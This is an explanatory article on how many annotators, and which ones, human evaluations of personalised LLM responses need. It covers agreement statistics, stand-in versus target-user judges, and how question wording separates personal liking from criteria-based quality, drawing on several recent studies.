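# How many annotators, and which ones, a human evaluation of personalised LLM responses needs

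## What a human preference evaluation measures, and when its result generalises

In a human preference evaluation, people compare AI systems by reading their outputs and recording which one they prefer, or how well each one meets some standard. Researchers use these evaluations on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when a program cannot check the quality of a response. Many chatbots now adapt their responses to the individual user, based on earlier conversations, a stored profile or preferences the user has typed in. These responses are hard to evaluate because two sensible people can want different things from the same answer. Human judgements also cost money, and several recent evaluations used between two and six people. Whether their conclusions would hold with other people depends on how many took part, who they were and what the researchers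 asked them.

### A small example

Suppose a team wants to know which of two systems, A and B, gives better cooking advice to users who have asked for short answers. The team writes 50 prompts and collects a response from each system to every prompt. It then shows the 50 pairs to three annotators (people who rate or compare model responses) without telling them which system wrote which response. Ana picks A's response 30 times, Ben 35 times and Chloe 25 times. A is therefore chosen 90 times out of 150, a win rate of 60 per cent.

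Some vocabulary for the parts of this:

- An item is one prompt together with the response, or pair of responses, to judge. N is the number of items, here 50.
- K is the number of ratings that the team collects for each item, here 3.
- The annotator pool is the set of distinct people whose ratings enter the evaluation, here also 3.

K, the number of ratings per item, equals the size of the annotator pool only when every annotator judges every item. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) collected ten ratings for each of 2,262 scenarios from a pool of 550 people, so the average annotator judged about 41 scenarios. (Their annotators chose between two courses of action in an everyday dilemma, not between two model responses, but K is counted the same way.) In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), six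 graduate students each judged 12 of the 32 comparisons, so K averaged a little over two.

Annotators can judge responses in different formats. In a rating, the annotator scores a single response on a scale. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1–5 scale for how well a response fits a user's preference. If the user likes only one kind of thing and the response suggests only other kinds, it scores 1. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses and picks one or declares a tie. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) mixed the two formats by showing people a generic and a personalised response and offering five answers, from strongly preferring the generic one to strongly preferring the personalised one. Ratings can reveal that both systems are bad, which a comparison cannot. But one annotator may give a 4 where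 another would give a 3 for the same quality, a problem that comparisons avoid.

A win rate depends on how ties are counted, so an evaluation needs a rule for them. When Guo and colleagues had people compare their synthetic conversations with those from an older dataset, the new ones won 69 per cent of the time, tied 18 per cent and lost 13 per cent. The win rate is 69 per cent if a tie counts as nothing, 78 per cent if it counts as half a win, and 84 per cent if ties are excluded.

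A personalised response is one that a system has adapted to a particular user's history, profile or stated preferences. The target user is the person, real or described, for whom the system adapted it. A preference-conditioned response is a narrower case in which the model's input contains an explicit preference, such as "keep answers short". *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies this narrower case by placing a one-sentence preference alongside a factual question. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, the preference can be much harder to find because some of the simulated users never state it and only reveal it through anecdotes and complaints spread over several conversations. Because these users are synthetic, someone else has to judge whether a response suits them.

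The meaning of the 60 per cent win rate in the cooking example depends on the question the team asked. "Which response do you prefer?" collects personal preferences, meaning what the annotators would like for themselves. "Which response better follows the request for a short answer?" collects criteria-based judgements, in which annotators apply a stated standard they need not share. Chloe may love long, chatty recipes and still see that the 40-word one follows the request. Readers cannot tell from the win rate alone which kind of judgement it reflects. Either way, it describes three people's answers to one question across 50 prompts, and any claim about users in general needs further argument.

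### Agreement statistics

Researchers usually defend a human evaluation by showing that the annotators agreed with each other. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. Ana's and Ben's choices line up like this:

| | Ben chose A | Ben chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chose A | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Ana chose B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

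They agree on 35 items out of 50, or 70 per cent. Some of that would have happened anyway. Ana chose A 60 per cent of the time and Ben 70 per cent, so if each had picked blindly at those rates, both would have landed on A with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and both on B with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could have been:

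κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa, used for scales with several points, treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Cohen's kappa handles two annotators at a time. Krippendorff's alpha (α) handles any number, copes with annotators who skipped items, and works with categories or scales. It starts from disagreement:

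α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Ana and Ben disagree on 30 per cent of items. Of their 100 combined choices, 65 are for A and 35 for B, so two choices drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 65 × 35 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.46. Alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.46, again about 0.35. Alpha is more practical for a design like Taubenfeld and colleagues', where any two of the 550 people may share few scenarios or none.

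Both statistics depend on how lopsided the answers are. Suppose Ana and Ben had each chosen A 45 times out of 50, with both choosing A on 41 items and both choosing B on one. They would agree on 84 per cent of items, but kappa would be only 0.11, because two people who nearly always choose A will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Raw percentages are therefore hard to interpret alone. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six annotators each matched an LLM judge (a model that scores responses in place of a person) on 71 to 97 per cent of records, depending on the annotator and the task, but how far those figures exceed chance depends on how often the annotators and the judge gave each verdict.

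### Why agreement is not validity

A result is valid if it measures what the researchers say it measures. Annotators can agree closely and still all be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found this in a related task, in which people and LLMs decided whether a fact about a user should affect the answer to a prompt. Five LLMs agreed with each other more (average kappa 0.597) than three human annotators did (0.426), but the average kappa between LLMs and humans was only 0.300. Each human marked about 20 per cent of the facts as relevant, while the LLMs marked 40–60 per cent. Anyone who looked only at agreement among the LLMs would have wrongly trusted their judgements. A few people with the same training and habits could likewise share a bias that their kappa would not reveal.

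Agreement also depends on choices that researchers make before the main study begins:

- They choose the people. Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot with seven annotators, removed two whose answers looked far from the rest, and kept three whose pairwise kappas fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The same three went on to judge the personalised responses. This is a reasonable way to weed out careless work, but it can also remove somebody careful with unusual taste.
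- They choose the items. Itzhak and colleagues kept comparisons that were not too long and on which at least two LLM judges agreed. Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.80 on the ordinary prompts, and lower agreement on the eight personalised comparisons, which the authors call inconclusive.
- They train the annotators. Guo and colleagues' two annotators first had a short calibration session with the scoring rubric, then reached 0.77 on 20 shared items. With 20 items, one changed verdict moves raw agreement by five percentage points.
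- They decide what to compare. Okite and colleagues' kappa of 0.85 is between an LLM judge and the majority vote of four people. Taking the vote first removes the disagreement among the four, so the figure is no guide to how well they agreed.

For these reasons, a kappa of 0.8 from one study and a kappa of 0.3 from another do not measure quality on a common scale, even if both are correct.

### Where disagreement comes from

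A low kappa is ambiguous too. Ana and Ben disagreed on 15 items, and there are three different things that could have happened.

- Error. Ana skimmed a response, or clicked the wrong button. Shown the same item next week, she might well answer differently.
- Unclear criteria. The instructions said "short". Ana counted words, while Ben considered whether the response was longer than the question needed. Both were careful, and they were answering different questions.
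- Stable differences in taste. Both read carefully and understood the question in the same way. Ana likes a bare list of steps and Ben wants a reason for each one. They would give the same answers next week.

Kappa does not distinguish between disagreement caused by random error, unclear criteria and differences in taste, but each calls for a different response. Random error averages out as K grows. Unclear criteria call for a better question, because collecting more ratings of a vague one mostly gives a more precise estimate of something ill-defined. Differences in taste are part of the finding. If four people in ten want the longer recipe, a majority vote discards that fact, which may be the most useful one in the data for a system meant to adapt to individuals.

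Some of this can be tested. Showing annotators a few items twice gives an estimate of error. Rewriting the instructions and running the disputed items again shows how much of the dispute was about wording. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested attention. Before collecting preferences, they had three annotators check that each scenario tested the personality statement behind it, and for 100 scenarios they secretly swapped in the wrong statement. Rejections rose from 8 per cent to 87 per cent, and the swapped scenarios that passed happened to make sense with the wrong statement. This is good evidence that these annotators were not careless, but no attention test can show whether disagreements come from differences in taste.

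Itzhak and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on their personalised items to longer responses that were harder to judge, which would mean the extra disagreement was error. With eight items, differences in taste seem about as plausible an explanation.

### Three ways a result can generalise

"A beats B" can be true of the original evaluation and fail when somebody repeats it. What matters is which part changes.

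A result generalises to new items if Ana, Ben and Chloe would still favour A on 50 new prompts. Whether they would depends on N and on how the team picked the prompts. In an evaluation of personalised responses, an item also contains a target user or a preference, and there can be far fewer of those than N. Okite and colleagues' dataset has 7,208 questions, but its three sources of questions have only 11, 14 and 12 preferences, so it covers few kinds of user.

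Generalising to new annotators like these means that three other people, recruited in the same way, would also favour A. This depends on the number of annotators, and extra prompts cannot make up for having too few. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people the team could have recruited like A's terse style, 40 per cent like B's fuller one, and each person's taste settles every comparison. If the team draws three people at random, B will win about 35 per cent of the time because at least two of them prefer its style, whether they judge 50 prompts or 5,000. In 28 per cent of draws, again regardless of the number of prompts, all three will have the same taste and agree on every item.

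The usual margin of error does not show this. For 90 wins out of 150, the textbook 95 per cent interval is about 52 to 68 per cent, which looks like a fairly safe win for A. But the formula assumes the 150 choices are independent, as if 150 different people had each judged a different prompt. Three people made all of them, and their individual win rates for A were 50, 60 and 70 per cent.

A result generalises to people of other backgrounds if A would still win with annotators from another country, age group or profession. Adding more annotators of the same sort does little to establish this. Taubenfeld and colleagues' 550 annotators came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Their choices were similar across the age, gender and nationality groups the researchers could observe, which is reassuring about those groups but much weaker evidence about anyone else. Zhang and colleagues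 say that their data are in English and probably reflect mostly Western ideas of what is helpful or intrusive. To make a claim about people outside the pool, researchers need either ratings from those people or a good reason to think that background does not affect the result.

### How many annotators recent papers used

The six papers below illustrate the range. They are not a survey, and no typical number follows from them.

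| Paper | Annotators | Amount judged | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2 | 100 responses, 20 of them shared | Check an LLM judge's scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 1,101 ratings | Compare personalised with generic responses |
| Okite and colleagues | 4 (the authors) | 200 responses | Check an LLM judge of whether responses followed a preference |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 6 | 32 comparisons, 12 per annotator | Check LLM judges' choices between responses |
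| Wang and colleagues | 6 | 102 records | Check LLM judges of personalisation's side effects |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 550 | 2,262 scenarios, 10 ratings each | Find out which of two actions people prefer |

Four of the six used people to check an LLM judge, which then did most of the scoring. A small pool of annotators is easier to defend if the judge applies a clear rule, such as whether a response followed a stated preference, because competent annotators should mostly agree. It is harder to defend if the judge has to pick the response a user would like better, because the check shows only that the judge matches the tastes of a few people, and every score it produces has the same limitation.

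Taubenfeld and colleagues needed more ratings per item for a different reason. They wanted to measure how people divide on each dilemma as well as which action the majority chooses. With three ratings, the share of people choosing an action can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so the ratings cannot show an even split.

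## Deciding whose judgement counts: the user, a stand-in or a general annotator

The team comparing cooking assistants could report its result in at least three ways:

- Users like A's answers better.
- A follows the request for short answers better.
- Most people find A's answers better.

Any of these claims could be reported with the same 60 per cent win rate, but each needs different judges. To find out what users like, the team needs the users who asked for short answers. To find out whether A follows the request, it can use almost anybody who can carefully compare a response with the request. A claim about most people needs a sample that resembles people in general.

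Researchers often cannot reach the target users, or have invented them, so they use stand-in annotators, who judge responses on those users' behalf. Three of the four human studies in this section used stand-ins.

### How the judge changes the win rate

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, define "social preference" as the average of individual users' preferences:

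π_s(y | c) = E_u[π_p(y | u, c)]

Here c is the context, including the prompt, and y is a response. The term π_p(y | u, c) describes how strongly user u favours that response in that context, and E_u averages over all users. The average no longer depends on u, which is fine if a system gives everybody the same answer, but a personalised system is supposed to give different people different answers.

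Suppose 60% of users want terse recipes and 40% want full ones. A personalised system gives each user the style they want. A competing generic system gives everyone a medium-length recipe. All users prefer their own style to the medium one, and the medium one to the opposite style.

Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer terse recipes, 40 per cent prefer full ones, and a personalised system always gives users the kind they prefer. If users judge the responses written for them, the system wins 100 per cent of the time. If people drawn at random from the same population judge those responses by their own preferences, a terse response has a 60 per cent chance of reaching someone who prefers terse recipes, and a full one has a 40 per cent chance of reaching someone who prefers full ones. Since 60 per cent of the responses are terse and 40 per cent are full, the win rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4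 = 0.52, which is barely above chance even though the system is perfect. Hiring more annotators would only make the 52 per cent estimate more precise.

Stand-ins would give a win rate between those from users and general annotators. If they applied the user's taste on three items out of four and their own on the fourth, the win rate would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.88, or 88 per cent. The problem shrinks as tastes converge. With a 90/10 split in taste, random annotators judging for themselves would give 82 per cent.

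"Most people find it better" is ambiguous when the system is personalised. It could mean that most people would choose this particular response, which a team can test by having a population sample read it and vote. It could also mean that most people would be happier with the personalised system, in which case each person in the sample needs to judge responses written for them.

### What speaks for and against each kind of judge

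Only target users can report their own satisfaction. They also know things that no profile contains. Guan and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to state their preferences, unable to put them into words or unaware of them. The same person may also want a professional tone in a technical discussion and some warmth in a casual one. Someone who asked for short answers last month might want every detail when cooking for a guest with a nut allergy.

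The drawbacks are mostly practical. The system has to produce fresh responses for each user, who must first share some history. Usually only one person can judge each response, so there is no second rating to help catch mistakes. Users can also be pleased by a wrong answer. For example, a cook who enjoys the friendly tone may not notice that the recipe undercooks the chicken. A team testing a claim about what users like wants to measure subjective reactions, although Guan and colleagues list high subjectivity among the weaknesses of human evaluation.

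Trained annotators are well suited to checking whether a response follows a stated preference. Several of them can judge the same response, and another team can repeat the check. But a response can follow a preference without pleasing the person who stated it. Zhang and colleagues describe responses that open with a phrase like "Given your interest in machine learning" and then barely adapt the content. An annotator checking whether the response used the profile might pass it, while the user might find it robotic or intrusive. A better-worded question can reduce this problem, but an annotator still can't report the user's own reaction.

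A population sample is the right choice for decisions that affect everybody alike, such as which style a chatbot should use before it knows anything about the user. It is also the most expensive group to recruit properly, and a majority verdict can hide that the system serves a minority badly. None of the four human studies below used a population sample.

### Three annotators judging for strangers

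Zhang and colleagues wanted to test personalisation on real people instead of invented ones. Their users came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that identifies people only by a scrambled internet address. That left no practical way to ask the users what they thought, so three annotators from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, judged for them. The procedure ran as follows:

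1. An LLM read each user's conversations and listed the user's attributes, such as being a Java developer or preferring bullet points.
2. The researchers paired these users with prompts from a separate dataset. The three annotators decided which attributes should affect the answer to each prompt, and the majority verdict stood.
3. Five LLMs wrote personalised responses using those attributes, as well as generic responses without them.
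4. The same three annotators saw the profile, the prompt and the two responses in random order. For each relevant attribute, they marked on a five-point scale which response they preferred given that attribute.

The last step covered 80 items, most with several relevant attributes. This gave 367 item-attribute combinations, each rated three times, for a total of 1,101 ratings.

On the five-point scale, 3 is neutral and higher ratings favour the personalised response. The average human rating was 3.18. The annotators rated 54.6 per cent of personalised responses 3 or lower, meaning no better than the generic ones. Responses by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral on average, while personalisation made the responses of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 slightly worse. The three annotators agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.310.

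When the same five LLMs acted as judges, they all gave higher average ratings than the people did, ranging from 3.41 (Gemma 4) to 4.02 (Llama 3.3).

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally judge a personalised response. They add that averaging the ratings hides real differences between annotators, since reasonable people may want different amounts of adaptation.

### What three annotators can establish

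Read cautiously, the ratings show only that three people, judging 80 items on behalf of strangers, saw little benefit from personalisation. The researchers' broader claim, that personalised responses do not consistently improve quality for users, goes beyond the ratings in several ways.

The annotators influenced the responses as well as the scores, because they had chosen which attributes the LLMs should use. If they misjudged what mattered to a user, the response was personalised using the wrong attributes. Some of the profiles were probably wrong as well. In an earlier stage, annotators flagged many attributes as doubtful or incorrect, and 53.9 per cent of those were over-generalisations, such as deciding that a user "is learning French" after one translation request. A real user would spot this at once, but a stand-in who trusts the profile might reward a response for matching an attribute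 the user doesn't have.

The users also never asked the questions in the prompts, so the study can show whether an answer seems to suit a person with a given profile, but not whether it meets a need the person had. These problems do not all bias the ratings in the same direction, so it is hard to say whether real users would have been more or less impressed.

The 54.6 per cent figure for "no better" covers both "worse" and "the same", so it does not mean that most people preferred the generic response. The average of 3.18 is on the personalised side of neutral.

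How well three annotators can support the finding that LLM judges are too generous depends on the judge. Llama 3.3's average score was 0.84 points above the human average on a five-point scale, and three other annotators would have to be much keener on personalisation to close that gap. Gemma 4's average was only 0.23 points above the human one. With a weighted kappa of 0.310, three slightly more generous annotators could plausibly erase that difference.

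The researchers also compared how judges ordered the responses, using Spearman's rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship). The best LLM judge reached 0.376 with the average human rating. This looks poor until one considers how well another person would have done. The annotators' correlation with each other was 0.325. If a fourth annotator agreed with each of them to the same extent, that person's correlation r′ with the average of the three would be roughly

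r′ = r / √((1 + 2r) / 3) = 0.325 / √0.55 ≈ 0.44

The answer is approximate because the formula treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, but the difference between 0.38 and 0.44 is small. The researchers may well be right to conclude that LLM judges are unreliable substitutes for human evaluation, but a fourth human would also have been a fairly unreliable substitute for these three.

Comparisons within the same annotators' ratings are more reliable, because an annotator who is generous to everything raises the scores on both sides and the effect cancels out. The researchers checked whether judges gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned a user's attribute. The human annotators' ratings differed by only 0.03 points between responses with and without such mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored responses with them 0.39 points lower. The three annotators could still have unusual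 views about responses that mention a user's attributes.

### Judging for a described persona

Some researchers avoid doubtful profiles by inventing the target user. The six graduate students in Itzhak and colleagues' study compared coding answers on behalf of two personas, a novice who values clear, detailed explanations and an advanced developer who wants concise technical answers. The researchers told the students to ignore correctness and choose the response that would serve the persona better.

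The students judged two kinds of prompt. Original prompts came straight from coding benchmarks, and personalised prompts were the same tasks rewritten with the persona's needs in them. Agreement between the students differed sharply between the two:

| Prompts | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Shared judgements, summed over 15 pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 94% ± 15 | 0.80 ± 0.39 | 35 |
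| Personalised | 8 | 40% ± 43 | −0.17 ± 0.58 | 24 |

A negative kappa means that two people agreed less often than chance would predict. The ± figures are standard deviations across pairs of annotators, and they are very large because each pair judged so few of the same items. The 15 pairs shared an average of 1.6 items on personalised prompts (24 shared judgements in total) and 2.3 on original prompts. Two people who share two items can agree on only 0, 50 or 100 per cent of them. All six students judged two calibration items, which account for about half of the 59 shared judgements in the table.

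Itzhak and colleagues are right to be cautious about the −0.17, but the samples are hardly large enough for the 0.80 to support their method.

Their explanation, that the personalised items were harder to judge, draws on interviews after the study. The students called the task difficult and exhausting, and some admitted to skimming the longest responses and relying on rules of thumb. The students also found it hard to tell whether a response met a persona's technical requests, such as a particular kind of complexity analysis, when they did not share or fully understand those requests.

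Shorter responses or better pay might reduce skimming, but the failure to understand what the persona wants comes from using stand-ins at all. An advanced developer who asked for a complexity analysis would know whether the answer contained a useful one. Adding more graduate students would make kappa steadier but wouldn't give any of them that knowledge.

The students also judged seven separate qualities. On the original prompts, pairs of students agreed 98 per cent of the time about which response had the better tone for the persona, but only 56 per cent of the time about which fitted the persona's way of working and 49 per cent about which was clearer. In much of this disagreement, one student declared a tie and the other chose a response. With so few items these figures are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that stand-ins find some aspects of another person's preferences much easier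 to judge than others.

Standing in for a user looks easier in an older study, *PERSONA*. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) generated 1,586 synthetic people whose characteristics roughly matched US census data, then tested whether LLMs could express these people's preferences. For the human part, they assigned 80 Prolific participants to 20 of the personas, four to each. Participants were told to set aside their own preferences, and each answered ten questions as their persona, choosing between possible answers and explaining why.

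GPT-4 and the human participants mostly reached kappas between 0.6 and 0.8 when they imitated the same persona. The paper is inconsistent about which model did best: it highlights GPT-4's high agreement with people in one paragraph, then reports in the next that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with them more. The study is best read as early evidence that LLMs and people can interpret a persona similarly, and not used to rank the models.

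Some design features probably raised agreement. Each participant considered only one persona, and for each persona the researchers used the majority choice of three people, with a fourth as a spare in case they had to drop someone. The choices may also have been fairly easy, since a model had rewritten an ordinary answer to suit the persona.

The agreement is harder to interpret, because it could come from understanding or from a shared stereotype. One persona in the dataset is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, liberal, outgoing and fond of gardening. Four people and an LLM might all agree on which answer she would like, but there is no real woman to ask whether they are right. Participants were told that the person might not exist. Castricato and colleagues warn that synthetic personas can reinforce stereotypes.

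The size of the pool can mislead, because only four of the 80 annotators judged for any one persona. The annotators also may not have resembled the US population, even though the personas did.

### Letting people judge what was written for them

Stories are a good test of personal taste because there is rarely one correct story. In *PREFINE*, Ueda and Takayanagi (2025) asked 14 graduate students to judge stories that a system had written for them. All 14 first rated the same four film synopses from 1 to 10 and explained their ratings, and these responses served as their history. Three methods then each wrote one story for each of four premises, so every participant rated 12 stories on the same scale. The session took about an hour.

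| Method | How it used the reader's history | Mean rating | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREFINE | Built a simulated version of the reader, which wrote its own criteria and used them to revise the story | 7.82 | 1.35 |
| Self-Refine | Ignored it and revised the story against fixed criteria of good storytelling | 6.70 | 1.98 |
| Prompt-Persona | Added it to the prompt | 5.39 | 2.67 |

These ratings have no Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two annotators, because only one person rated each story.

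Ueda and Takayanagi instead calculated the mean and standard deviation of each participant's ratings for each method, then averaged these across participants. The average standard deviation was 0.98 for PREFINE and 1.53 for Prompt-Persona, so a typical reader's ratings of PREFINE varied less from story to story. They also fitted a regression model that accounted for differences in how generously participants rated and how appealing the premises were. PREFINE's advantage over Self-Refine had a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.55 to 1.87 on the model's underlying scale, well above zero. It would help to know how many of the 14 participants gave PREFINE their highest average, since a few could have disliked it without this being visible in the mean.

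These participants are the right people to judge whether readers like the stories, but it is less clear why they liked them. Self-Refine beat Prompt-Persona by 1.3 points without any information about the reader, so general writing quality evidently mattered a great deal to these participants. It could explain part of PREFINE's lead too. Ueda and Takayanagi offer some evidence against this. They had GPT-4o score 200 sets of stories for general quality, and it rated PREFINE about level with Self-Refine (a difference of −0.30, with an interval from −0.93 to 0.32). But GPT-4o may judge writing quality differently from these readers.

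A more direct test would have participants also rate some stories written for other participants, without knowing which were which. Suppose they gave those PREFINE stories an average of 7.3, compared with 7.8 for their own. About 0.5 of the 1.1-point lead over Self-Refine would come from personal fit, and 0.6 from quality that other readers also enjoy. Swapping stories would also mean that several people rate the same story, which makes it possible to calculate agreement statistics again.

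All 14 participants rated the same four synopses at the start of the study, and their agreement on those would show how much their tastes differed. If they all liked the same films, there were few differences in taste to personalise for.

Having users judge for themselves settles whose taste counts, but it does not make those users representative. The 14 participants here were graduate students from one university, and a claim about readers in general would need a more varied group.

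### Checking stand-ins against users

None of these four studies collected a user's own verdict and a stand-in's verdict on the same response, so their data cannot show how accurate the stand-ins were. A team that plans to rely on stand-ins can find out with a pilot:

1. Recruit a small group of real users and have them choose between two responses to their own prompts.
2. Show the same pairs to stand-ins, along with whatever profile they will have in the main study.
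3. Show the pairs to other annotators without the profile, and ask which response they would like for themselves.

The annotators without a profile provide the baseline. If they match the users' choices 70 per cent of the time and stand-ins match those choices 75 per cent of the time, the profile has added only five points, and most of the match comes from one response being better for nearly everyone. A result of 85 per cent for stand-ins against 55 per cent for annotators without a profile would be much stronger evidence that the stand-ins are judging for the user.

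Showing users a few of their own pairs again after a break is also worthwhile. If they repeat their choices only 85 per cent of the time, a stand-in can't be expected to match those choices much more often.

The team should compare the win rates from stand-ins and users, as well as how often their judgements match. Stand-ins who make random mistakes will pull the win rate towards 50 per cent, but those who consistently favour longer responses could make the wrong system win, even if they match the users on most items.

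### Matching the claim to the judge

When a team cannot reach its target users, the simplest remedy is often to make a narrower claim. For example, the ratings can support the claim that three annotators who read a profile saw little benefit, which is a useful finding.

| Claim | Who should judge | What they need to see | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like the personalised response | Target users | Responses to their own prompts | Whether they like the personal fit or the general quality, unless they also rate responses written for others |
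| The response follows the stated preference | Trained annotators | The preference, a clear criterion and the response | Whether following it pleases the user |
| The response suits a person of this description | Several stand-ins for each description | The full description and both responses | Whether real people who fit the description would agree |
| Most people prefer this response to that one | A population sample | Both responses, without a profile | Whether it suits the person for whom the system wrote it |
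| Most people are happier with the personalised system | A population sample, with each person acting as a target user | Personalised and generic responses to their own prompts | Which people are less happy with it, unless the sample is large enough to compare groups |

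## Wording the question so that liking and quality come apart

If a team asks "Which response is better?", each annotator has to decide what "better" means. An annotator may choose the longer of two recipes because he enjoys detail, because he thinks the user would, or because the shorter one contains a mistake. The team records the same vote in every case. To learn the reason, it has to ask several questions and define each one precisely enough that annotators don't answer a different one.

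### Inviting opinions or applying a rule

The standard terms for this choice come from research on labelling text, where *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write one view into guidelines and ask annotators to apply it, whether or not they share it. Someone studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. For chatbot responses, descriptive annotation collects personal preferences and prescriptive annotation collects judgements based on set criteria.

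Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
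| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Kappa is low in two of the groups despite raw agreement above 70 per cent, because most posts got the same label.)

The group with the short definition agreed no better than the people who gave their personal feelings, even though its question mentioned criteria, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance rely on their own views. "Which response follows the user's preference better?" probably has the same weakness unless the team says what counts as following. Hate speech is an unusually divisive subject, so the effect may be smaller for recipes.

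The type of annotation also determines how to interpret disagreement. When annotators follow detailed guidelines, disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines, and the team can fix either. When the team asks for opinions, kappa measures at best how subjective the task is.

### Opinion questions in practice

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, took the descriptive approach when they built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. They told annotators to give only their personal opinion. *CommunityBench* (2026) gave nearly the opposite instruction. Its three annotators had to choose the response that better represented a particular community, avoiding personal bias and relying solely on a written profile of that community. Given the same two responses, one person could follow each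 instruction faithfully and make a different choice.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with LLMs and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. They recorded the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Unlike a simple choice between responses, a slider shows how strongly somebody prefers one, but the scores, like other ratings, are hard to compare between people.

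Even a well-worded opinion question can only reveal preferences that the responses allow people to express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 LLMs answer everyday prompts, taking four independent responses at a time. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets contained a response that reflected traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. Similarly, if the cooking team's A and B both answer in about 40 words, no question about the pair will reveal who likes long recipes.

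### One item, four questions

Suppose a user who has asked for short answers types, "How do I cook dried kidney beans in a slow cooker?" Response A has two sentences: soak the beans overnight and drain them, then cook them in fresh water on low for eight hours. Response B, at 200 words, adds that the beans need a hard boil for at least ten minutes before they go into the slow cooker, explains why, and suggests three seasonings. The boiling matters because undercooked kidney beans contain a toxin that a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy.

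Ana, Ben and Chloe each answer four questions about the pair:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response do you prefer for yourself? | A | B | B |
| Which response would this user prefer? | A | A | B |
| Does each response follow the request for a short answer? | A yes, B no | A yes, B no | A yes, B no |
| Is each response accurate and complete? | Both yes | A no, B yes | A no, B yes |

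B wins by two votes to one if the team asks annotators which response they prefer. A wins by the same margin if the team asks which one the user would like, and all three annotators choose A on following the request. Two of the three reject A on accuracy. A team that asked only one question could have reported a win for either system, depending on the question.

Annotators compare the two responses when answering the questions about their own preference and the user's preference. They judge each response separately when answering the questions about the request and accuracy, because both responses might fail.

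The wording "accurate and complete" needs more work. Response A contains no false statements but leaves out a necessary step. An annotator focusing on accuracy could pass it while another focusing on completeness could reject it, and they would disagree only because of the wording. Asking about accuracy and completeness separately would avoid this. "Complete" also needs a definition that doesn't penalise every short answer, such as "leaves out no step or warning that the user needs".

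### What the gaps between answers reveal

Ben prefers B for himself but thinks the user would prefer A, so he seems to have set his own taste aside. Chloe answers B to both questions. She may be projecting her own taste onto the user, but one item is not enough to tell. Suppose she rates 50 items, and her own preference conflicts with the user's stated preference on 20 of them. If she predicts that the user would share her preference on 15 of those 20, she is probably projecting. The other 30 items provide little evidence either way, because her taste and the user's stated preference favour the same response.

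Chloe also thinks that A follows the request but that the user would prefer B. This could be a sensible judgement, since most people who want a short answer would still want the missing step that prevents food poisoning. A one-sentence reason would show whether she was thinking of that step or just likes detail. If many annotators give answers like hers for good reasons, the stated preference covers only part of what users want.

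A response can follow a user's preference closely and still get the facts wrong. One question in Okite and colleagues' dataset is where you would have to carry books all day, and the correct option is a university. After learning that the user disliked uncreative responses, a model chose "large city" and invented a book-loving superhero who lives there. Annotators could reasonably have said that this response followed the preference, even though its answer was wrong.

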